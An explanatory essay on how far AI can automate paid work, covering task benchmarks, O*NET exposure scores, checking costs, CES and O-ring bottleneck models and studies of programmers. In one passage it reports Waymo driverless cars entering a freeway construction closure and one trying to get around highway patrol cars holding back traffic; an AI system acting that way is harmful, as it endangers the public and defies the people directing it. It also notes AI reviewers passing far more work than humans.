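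None of these percentages is an estimate of the share of all paid work that AI can do. Estimating that share would require a random sample of everything people do at work, weighted by the time it takes. OpenAI's test comes closest, but it covers only digital tasks that someone could write down as an assignment, and most jobs include a lot of work that nobody writes down. A pass shows that automating the task is technically possible, but a failure is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the same model may succeed with more time or better software.

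### Gradual or sudden progress

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI becomes good at a few tasks suddenly or at most tasks gradually. If progress comes in "crashing waves", translators might lose their work within a year while accountants notice no change. In a "rising tide", AI gets a little better at both jobs every month, so people in both can see the change coming.

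In one study, experienced workers provided more than 60,000 evaluations of how well AI models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks, derived from the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database of occupations. The study found little evidence that AI's abilities jump suddenly on small sets of tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate was above 70%. If the trend continues, models will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

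This sample is much larger than any of the others, which makes it less likely that there is a large group of text-based tasks AI can't do. But the standard is lower, since the forecast counts work of minimally sufficient quality as a success. The researchers also selected tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their result doesn't conflict with the uneven results for freelance projects, where AI has to work with pictures, sound and 3D models.

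Gradual improvement in AI's ability can still change employment suddenly. Suppose a firm will let AI answer customers' letters unsupervised only if at least 98% of the answers are acceptable. As AI improves from 70% to 97%, the firm keeps its staff, though each of them may get through more letters. After a small further improvement, nobody needs to check the answers. Hong and colleagues expect progress at Epoch to work like this, with staff handing over each task when AI reaches their standard for it.

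The forecast of 88% to 97% also falls short of full automation. How much of AI's work people would still have to check depends on whether they can predict which tasks it will fail, as in Narayanan's example of an agent with 70% accuracy.

### Physical work

All of these tests leave out physical work, which is part of even a bookkeeper's job. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers or pass intelligence tests like an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals' ability to see and move has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it may be much less complex.

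A more practical reason is the shortage of training data for robots. Developers could train language models on the enormous amount of text people had already written. Nobody has a comparable record of what a plumber's hands feel when a rusty nut starts to turn, so robot developers have to collect such data themselves or make do with simulations.

AI has come closer to taking over driving than any other physical job. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets by November 2026. The company's own studies have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless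 freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026.

Waymo's record shows that a machine can do a skilled physical task in public, for paying customers, and more safely than people. It also shows how much rare situations matter, since a human driver who has never seen a patrol car blocking a freeway still understands what the officer wants. Waymo lost permission to use the freeways despite being safer on average, so the law can preserve human work in driving, as it can in signing audits, after machines have become good at it.

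A self-driving taxi only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, while a general-purpose robot has to handle objects that differ in weight, stiffness and friction all day. The best recent scores for this kind of work come from simulators. On one such test, RoboDojo Sim, Anthropic reports a score of 64.9% for Fable 5.2, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also writes code and analyses company accounts, so its large gain over Fable 5.1 suggests that general progress in AI now helps with robotics as well.

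The score falls far short of showing that robots could clean hotel rooms or mend taps. A simulator only approximates how a bedsheet folds or a wet glass slips, and a program that succeeds in simulation may fail on a real arm with worn joints in bad lighting. A physical equivalent of the Remote Labor Index would put robots in a few hundred unfamiliar buildings, give them jobs that customers had paid for, and have those customers decide whether to accept the results. The robots would also have to be quick, because a hotel can't use a machine that takes three hours to make up a room.

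### What has happened to employment

In employment figures, the clearest sign of an effect from AI so far is among young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the most exposed occupations but not in less exposed ones.

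The gap appeared after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and widened in the nine months after the paper came out, while older workers show no similar gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found that the gap remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and when the technology industry is left out. These checks address the main rival explanations, which are higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also found that employment trends in an occupation are correlated with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to assist workers. One would expect this if AI were causing the gap, although a correlation between occupations can't prove it.

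Across all ages, the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations is modest, partly because young workers are a small share of the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford sample, so even if one in five of them lost their jobs to AI, total employment would fall by only about 1.5%. Young workers may be the first to lose out because employers tend to give beginners well-defined tasks, the kind AI does best in Epoch's tests.

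The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) also found a decline in junior employment. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the effect will show up in hiring well before it shows up in total employment. For example, if a firm with 1,000 employees loses 100 a year and hires 80 replacements instead of 100, its hiring drops by 20% but its headcount drops by only 2% that year.

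The Stanford result is informative mainly because it compares occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. If hiring of young people fell among warehouse workers as well as junior analysts, something other than AI, such as a weak economy, would probably have caused at least part of the drop.

A comparison with past trends is harder to interpret. Suppose a country has a million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. That shortfall reflects everything that has changed since the pandemic began, including interest rates and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. It also overstates the loss if white-collar job growth was going to slow anyway, because some of the missing jobs would never have existed.

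Announced layoffs are another source of evidence. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count relies on the companies' own explanations. Some may credit AI because it is more flattering than admitting that sales are weak, while others may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

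Freelancers may feel the effects sooner, because a client can just decide not to post another project. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, described shifting demand for freelance services and found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies profit if clients hire people to work with AI, so they had reason to look for this result. Still, it comes from the same marketplace as the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and it suggests that some clients are paying for new kinds of work as AI learns to do existing work.

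AI models match experts on most GDPval tasks, yet their economic effects were still muted in early 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* uses this contrast to criticise such tests, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A firm whose employees work that way may need fewer beginners, but it still needs people to finish the task. Changes in employment are weak evidence of how close AI is to full automation. Employment may stay stable even if AI can do the work, because firms may be slow to reorganise or bound by law, and it may fall long before full automation, because assistance alone can reduce the number of people a firm needs.

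## Work that job descriptions and tests leave out

Most estimates of how much work AI could take over begin with a list of tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that most studies of AI exposure draw on O\*NET for this list, and that some researchers match its entries to job data from other countries. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu then use the share of work exposed to AI to estimate how much AI will add to output. Work that O\*NET leaves out is therefore also missing from many of those later estimates.

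### How a task list becomes an exposure score

O\*NET has about 18,800 task statements for 923 occupations. O\*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as "core" if at least 67% of the people surveyed find it relevant to the occupation and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. Other tasks are "supplemental". The survey also asks how often people do each task, but not how long it takes.

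The most widely used exposure scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had the language model GPT-4 judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe how such judgements become a number. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could halve the time by itself, and 0 if AI couldn't. It scores δ, usually set at 0.5, if the AI would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images. The score for an occupation is a weighted average:

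exposure = sum of (task's share of working time × task's score)

Suppose a worker spends 50% of their time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score 0.5 because AI needs extra software to speed them up, and 20% on tasks that AI can't speed up, which score 0. The job's exposure is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. A task scores 1 if AI halves the time it takes, which may leave a person doing the other half, so an exposure of 0.65 doesn't mean AI could automate 65% of the job.

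The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on δ. Using the 2023 scores, Mouchel and colleagues count 5.5 million US workers in occupations with an exposure above 0.5 if δ is 0, 36.2 million if it is 0.5, and 74.1 million if it is 1. Better measurements of AI can't settle which figure is right, because δ is a choice about how much today's scores should count software that nobody has built yet.

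### Old entries, wrong weights and missing links

Some of the list is old. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that O\*NET updated the task ratings for 78 occupations in release 30.0 and 80 in release 29.0. At that rate, updating all 923 occupations would take about twelve such releases. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the database is "rarely updated" and "super low quality".

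The judgements about AI go out of date faster than the tasks do, yet researchers were still using the 2023 scores in 2026. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate every task again, with recent news and research to consult. They then weighted the models' answers to fit how people use Anthropic's Claude. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Part of the change comes from new instructions to the models rather than progress in AI.

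The weights given to tasks are another source of error. Eloundou's group counted each core task as 1 and each supplemental task as a half, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this distinction explains only 1.3% of the variation in their estimates of how long tasks take. Counting tasks overstates the exposure of massage therapists but understates that of actuaries. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are exposed, but those tasks take up 89% of working time, most of it spent on calculation and analysis.

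O\*NET also doesn't record the order of tasks or which ones depend on which. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why this matters with the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, a person only has to check the report. If AI can do only the first, third and fifth steps, a person has to check its work three times. If each step takes an hour by hand and each check takes 20 minutes, AI saves 2 hours 40 minutes in the first case and 2 hours in the second, though 60% of the steps are exposed to AI in both.

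Long chains of steps are more likely to fail, since an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time gets three in a row right only 73% of the time. Still, Demirer and colleagues found that in real workflows, AI did a smaller share of the work where the exposed steps were more scattered, even after they controlled for how many steps were exposed.

Researchers sometimes drop tasks while preparing the data. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used a language model to keep only tasks that people can finish on a computer, in occupations that mainly use one. This and two other filters cut the number of tasks from 18,796 to 2,131. A similar filter in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) wrongly excluded some occupations, including nursing. Nurses spend much of their time with patients, but they also write records, which AI could help with.

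Comparing one exposure measure with another may not reveal these errors. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that the measures it compares share O\*NET as a source. If O\*NET omits part of a job, both measures omit it, so they may agree closely and still share the same error.

### Unlisted work

The effect of missing tasks is easy to calculate:

automated share of working time = share of time the list covers × automated share of that time

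Suppose a job's listed tasks cover only 60% of working time, and AI automates 80% of those tasks, weighted by time. AI has then automated 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the job, assuming it does none of the unlisted work. If it also did half of the unlisted work, the total would be 68%.

The 60% is only an illustration. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow for unlisted work by spreading seven hours of an eight-hour day over the listed tasks, which leaves one hour for everything else, including lunch and breaks. The list would then cover 87.5% of the day, and the answer would be 70% instead of 60%, but they chose the seven hours rather than measuring them.

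Tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully explain, is part of what job descriptions and tests leave out. For example, a baker can feel when dough needs more water. A task list can include "mix dough" and still omit what makes one baker better than another.

Job descriptions and tests also tend to leave out the work of noticing that something needs doing. A bookkeeper may spot that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice under different numbers, though nobody asked her to look for duplicates. A test in which an AI is told to find duplicate invoices doesn't measure whether the AI would have noticed them without being told to look.

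O\*NET does list coordination, but often too briefly to show most of the work. One task of survey researchers is to "Support, plan, and coordinate operations for single or multiple surveys." In practice, this could mean getting a client, a programmer and forty interviewers to agree on a new start date because the client has changed a question.

Exceptions are hard to test because each kind is rare. Suppose one payment in a thousand comes from a company that has changed its name and closed its old account. A clerk who handles 50 payments a day will see one about once a month, but a test of 200 payments has only an 18% chance of including one. Because there are many kinds of exception, together they can take up a large part of the clerk's week.

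Workers also take responsibility for results. A pharmacist who hands over a prescription is responsible for the dose, even if a machine counted the pills. This responsibility may take no time when everything goes well, so weighting tasks by the time they take can't capture its value.

### When checking costs more than doing

Somebody who answers for a machine's work needs a way to tell whether it is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of this checking will limit what firms gain from AI, because it falls much more slowly than the cost of doing the work. In their model, each task has two costs:

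cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (compute × knowledge)

cost to check = wage of the checker × feedback delay ÷ experience of the checker

Knowledge includes public information and a firm's private data. Feedback delay is the time it takes to discover a mistake, which is milliseconds when a computer rejects faulty code but years for a bad investment in a start-up. Doubling compute halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of checking.

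Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as

Δm = m_A − m_H

where m_A is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, and m_H is the share that people can check for less than the most a firm would pay for checking. Suppose an office has ten tasks. AI can do seven of them cheaply, and people can afford to check five, including four of those seven. The gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The "verifiable share", tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, is 0.4.

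Three of the seven tasks AI can do in this office are too expensive to check. The gap understates this problem because it is only two tasks, since people could also check one task that AI can't do. The verifiable share is more useful for judging how much automation a careful firm would allow.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen for two further reasons. If AI does the work that beginners used to learn from, fewer people will become experienced enough to check it. The fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that there will be too few experts later. Experts' corrections also become training data, so checking AI's work makes further automation cheaper.

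The model gives a good reason why checking could hold automation back, but it doesn't estimate how large the gap is. It also makes human checking indispensable partly by definition. Once a machine can measure something, such as whether a program passes a test, Catalini and colleagues count checking it as ordinary work that AI can do. People are left with whatever nobody has yet learned to measure, and the model can't establish how much that will be.

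Firms may automate a job even when checking the AI's work is expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for some tasks where they can't afford to check the results, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Firms already employ people whose work they can't fully check, so some will accept the same from AI.

### Learning from the work that people still do

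If machines can learn from the remaining human work, that work may not stay human. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which this happens. They assume that each task needs its own data, that doing the task produces this data, and that the data never goes out of date. People's productivity stays the same, but a machine's productivity at a task depends on the data D for that task:

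machine productivity = f × D^η

Here f is a constant that differs between tasks, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to data diminish. If η is 0.2, doubling the data makes a machine about 15% more productive. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

In this model, the share of tasks people do approaches zero over time if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is at most 1/η. Since η is below 1, 1/η is above 1, so the condition always holds when tasks are complements (σ below 1).

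Farboodi and colleagues describe labour as training its own replacement. The economy can't do without the tasks that machines do badly, so people keep doing them and produce more data each time. Machines' productivity rises without limit, while people's doesn't. The scarcity of the remaining human work also pushes wages up relative to the cost of machines, which gives firms more reason to switch. Complementing machines therefore doesn't protect workers permanently, and automation can't stop for good at, say, 90% of tasks.

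If tasks are very easy to substitute for one another (σ above 5 when η is 0.2), the economy may concentrate on tasks machines already do well and produce so little of the others that machines never catch up with people at them. This requires tasks to differ enough in how much machines gain from data, and data from one task to be useless for others. If data from every task helps with every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, automation again becomes complete in the limit.

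The last tasks can take a very long time to automate. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the share takes sixteen times as long. If people still did 10% of tasks after 5 years, they would do 5% after 80 years. But this delay depends heavily on the stock being fixed. In a version of the model where people can invest in more machines and all tasks are alike, automation finishes in a finite time.

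The result depends on the assumption that enough data will make machines arbitrarily productive at every task, which rules out any task that machines can never learn. The assumption that work produces data is also doubtful for work that job descriptions and tests leave out. For example, a bookkeeper who deletes a duplicate invoice may leave no record of how she noticed it. The basic model also leaves out new tasks.

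### Whether unmeasured work is safe from automation

A common argument is that machines could learn work that nobody can describe or measure, because modern AI learns from examples and doesn't need written rules. Computers recognise faces well, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do it. A robot with the right sensors could likewise learn to judge dough from examples of thousands of good and bad batches.

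This reply refutes the claim that tacit knowledge is out of reach in principle, but it depends on having examples that include both the situation and the outcome. AI companies are already paying lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples, and some employers are trying to record how their staff work. These efforts should capture much of what people do on a computer, but less of what colleagues decide in person. For rare exceptions, there may be too few examples even if an employer records everything.

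Checking can be automated, which weakens the argument that people will always have to do it. Software can check a mathematical proof however it was found, and a bookkeeping system can compare its ledger with the bank's records. Such checks work because the answer is much easier to test than to produce, or because the evidence comes from a separate source.

A second AI checking the first one's work is less reliable, because both may miss the same mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 entries. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves 5. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the checker misses all 25 of those and a few of the others, leaving about 27. AI checkers can also be far too lenient, as when the AI judge passed nearly three times as many freelance projects as human evaluators did. Using a different kind of model or separate evidence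 would help, but there may be no separate evidence for a decision whose results take ten years to appear.

Responsibility can be an obstacle to automation even when AI has the skill and data to do the work. A court can't usefully fine software, so a person or company has to answer for what it does, though this need not be the person who used to do the work. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees along with AI's output, much as insurers do. A company that guaranteed the accounts of 100,000 small businesses would need people to investigate claims, but far fewer than the bookkeepers those businesses employ now.

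## How tasks still done by people limit the gains

People may still have to check work, handle rare exceptions and take responsibility long after machines have taken over the other tasks. While they do, how much richer AI makes the economy depends on how well abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work. Economists usually study this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, in which the elasticity, σ, is the same between any two tasks, however much of each gets done.

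### Why unlimited work can add a limited amount

Imagine an economy of 100 workers and no capital, which produces 100 a year. Half of the workers do office tasks, the other half do physical tasks, and everyone earns 1. If σ is 0.5, the production function is

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ office work + 0.5 ÷ physical work)

At first there are 100 units of each kind of work, so output is 100. Then AI starts doing office work for free. With ten times as much office work, output rises to 182, and with a hundred times as much, to 198. It can never go above 200, because the 100 units of physical work keep the sum in brackets from falling below 0.005.

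For any number of tasks, and any σ other than 1, the function is

Y^ρ = α₁ × Y₁^ρ + α₂ × Y₂^ρ + …, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y₁ is the amount of the first task and α₁ is a weight for its importance. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so Y₁^ρ shrinks towards zero as Y₁ grows. If machines do the first task in unlimited amounts, its term therefore drops out of the sum, and the other tasks keep output finite. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and an unlimited amount of any one task makes output unlimited.

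A task is a bottleneck if its limited supply limits output, no matter how much there is of everything else. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links.

The size of the gain depends on how much the economy was spending on the tasks that become free. In a competitive market, a task's share of spending equals its share of the sum:

s₁ = α₁ × Y₁^ρ ÷ Y^ρ

Suppose the tasks that become free have a combined share s. When they drop out, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains:

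(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ

Solving for the gain gives

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This formula, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use for their simplest examples, assumes that all other resources stay where they are. The people who used to do the free tasks then produce nothing. If they can instead do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, those tasks get 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many workers, and output rises by that factor again:

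new Y ÷ old Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

In the example, the 50 office workers move to physical work, which doubles to 200 units, and output doubles from 200 to 400.

The table gives the number of times by which output would multiply:

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
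| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

If AI made 90% of the economy's work free, output would be ten times higher with all the displaced workers retrained for the remaining work than with none of them retrained. The real gain would probably fall between those two cases, because some bookkeepers could become electricians but many couldn't, and the move takes years.

The value of σ matters about as much. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as an upper limit on σ because the estimates include the effect of firms switching whole tasks from people to machines.

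### What infinite software would be worth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones applies the formula to software. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software multiplies GDP by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the gain is 0.9%.

The 2% gain seems low for something nearly every firm depends on because it is only the gain from having more software when firms already use it in most places where it is profitable. Losing all software would reduce GDP by far more than 2%, just as losing all workers would reduce it by far more than the wage bill. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

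The example counts only the tasks software does today. AI could let software take over tasks people do now, and s would then be much larger than 2%. Jones and Tonetti also work out the gain if machines did all cognitive work without limit, assuming that this work accounts for half of labour's pay, or a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3 and nobody changes jobs, GDP rises by just under 20%. If the office workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour available for them, the same function gives a rise of about 48%. Neither figure includes the value of inventions that unlimited cognitive work might produce.

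### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day, yet musicians now earn far more. If their pay hadn't risen, they would have left for industries where productivity, and therefore pay, had grown. As a result, concerts have become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Baumol's cost disease is this tendency for work whose productivity grows slowly to become relatively more expensive and take a growing share of spending.

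The same thing happens in the economy of 100 workers. When AI increases office work tenfold, the share of spending that goes on office tasks falls from 50% to 9%, because they have become much cheaper. Physical tasks take the other 91%, and each physical worker earns 3.3 instead of 1. With unlimited office work, physical workers would earn 4, and office workers who couldn't switch to physical work would earn nothing. In this simple economy, physical workers would still earn 4 if all the office workers joined them, because output would rise in proportion to the number of people doing physical work. In a real economy, the newcomers would at first have to share the existing vans, tools and buildings, which would hold pay down.

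Computers show the other side of the cost disease. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid for computers rose to 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, even though computers became vastly more powerful and took over more tasks. This is what one would expect if σ is below 1. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell although firms used far more of it. The figures are from 2024, so they miss most of the boom in spending on AI data centres.

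In a 2019 chapter on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked how AI could be compatible with the steady growth of the past. One possible answer is the cost disease, in which each newly automated task gets cheaper and takes a smaller share of spending, so improving it further adds less and less to growth.

### Bottlenecks inside a single job

A job can also have bottlenecks. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which the value of a product depends on the quality of every task that goes into it:

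value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. Kremer called this the O-ring model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though most of the shuttle's other parts worked.

Suppose a job has five tasks, a worker does each with a quality of 0.8, and the value of the output is the product of the five qualities, or about 0.33. If machines do four of the tasks perfectly, the value rises to 0.8. Improving the worker's remaining task from 0.8 to 0.9 then adds 0.1, compared with about 0.04 before automation. Partial automation has therefore widened the gap in value between a worker who is good at the remaining task and one who is mediocre at it.

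Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the week the worker spends on it. Splitting the week evenly gives a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that does one task with a quality of 0.4 is worse at it than the worker was, but the worker can now spend the whole week on the other task, and the value rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A firm that compared the machine with the worker on that task alone would have rejected the machine.

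Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, so automation can come in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. They find that workers' income can rise as long as automation is partial. They conclude that exposure scores, which average over the tasks in a job, overstate how many workers AI will displace. This is a fair criticism of the scores, but higher pay for the remaining workers doesn't guarantee the same number of jobs. That number depends on how much more customers buy.

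*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, argues that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. According to notes on a talk by Garicano from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, separation may be costly because people have to coordinate closely, because what they learn from one task helps with another, or because an employer can judge only the combined result. Translating instruction manuals is a loosely bundled job, since an agency can use machine translation and lose little, while a teacher's tasks are tightly bundled because marking homework shows what to explain the next day.

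Radiology is the usual example of a tight bundle. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, yet radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide how urgent each case is and sign the report. The shortage has other causes too, since an ageing population needs more scans and the law may require a doctor's signature even if the doctor adds nothing. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers, whose job AI can take over completely and whose wages he therefore expects to fall.

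A tight bundle of tasks may protect only the senior people in a profession. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that tight bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A law firm might keep its partners because clients want one person to take charge of a case, but stop hiring juniors to search through documents. This would fit the fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI.

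### Whether the remaining work is harder or easier

Pay also depends on whether machines take the harder or the easier parts of a job. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that did a lot of routine work 40 years ago. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them with difficult reconciliations and problems. Their wages rose 39%, but employment fell 32%. Scanners and computer systems took over the parts of inventory clerks' work that had required training, such as tracking and price calculations, and left them mostly counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13%, and employment grew 175%.

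Autor and Thompson explain the difference by who can do the remaining work. Automating the easy tasks leaves fewer people qualified for the job, so employers have to pay more. If the hard tasks are automated instead, more people qualify, and competition among them pushes pay down.

They tested this explanation on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. To measure expertise, they analysed the words in task descriptions, assuming that rare, specialised words indicate expert work. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference between occupations), its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. The measure is indirect, and a task described in common words may still take years to learn. Still, it helps explain why employment in routine occupations shrank while wages in some of them rose, which is difficult to account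 for if automation only reduces demand for workers.

For the bookkeepers described earlier, AI that records transactions but can't resolve discrepancies would probably mean fewer but better-paid jobs. AI that resolves discrepancies but can't take cheques to the bank would leave them with work almost anyone could do. The cost disease might still raise pay for that work if the whole economy were short of people to do it, so the effect on one occupation may differ from the effect on all workers.

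### Two studies of programmers

Programming is a useful test of these ideas because AI is already good at writing code, and programmers leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

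The table shows how much each measure of output rose, with the measures listed in order from the start of the process to the end. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposed change that awaits review, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete alone | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 290% |
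| Commits | 36% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues fitted a CES model to the autocomplete figures, with each stage combining the previous stage's output with human effort. The best fit had a σ of 0.25 and gave the earlier stage's output a share of 0.75. With these values, the formula for the gain when workers stay where they are implies that even unlimited lines of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59%. This limit applies only while people have to do the next stage. Autocomplete, which only helps with writing lines, stayed below it. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, probably because they also edit files themselves.

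The 180% figure is rough because it adds up effects that the researchers measured on partly different groups of developers, and because people tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check the effect of this timing, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that their commits stayed about 23% higher. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the increase but not most of it.

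The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them. If the second explanation is right, the bottleneck is customers' attention, which better programming tools won't increase.

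*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

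AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. A comparison of each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months puts the rise, cautiously, at 1.46 times. Much of the remaining increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

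Reviewing became the bottleneck because the company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, leaving each reviewer with twice as many to handle. The company responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer pull requests.

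Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this is only weak evidence that the code is as good as it was, because a security hole or a confusing design may cause no trouble for years. The study also counts the changes developers made without measuring their value to customers.

### Ways around a bottleneck

The formulas for the gain keep the remaining human tasks and σ fixed, but a firm with a costly bottleneck will look for ways around it. The company in He and colleagues' study found one within months by automating much of its reviewing. Redesigning the work can also make a small improvement in AI worth more than it seems. Demirer and colleagues, in their work on chains of tasks, find that gains from better AI are non-linear because firms regroup the steps of a job around what AI can do. In the earlier example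 of the data scientist, AI did the first, third and fifth steps, and a person checked each one. If AI can also do the second step, it can do the first three in a row with one check at the end. The data scientist then saves the hour spent on the second step plus one 20-minute check.

Redesign can also create work for people. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that when some tasks disappear from a job, the remaining ones may expand and new ones may emerge. At least for now, every firm that hands work to AI needs someone to decide what to ask for and what to do when something goes wrong.

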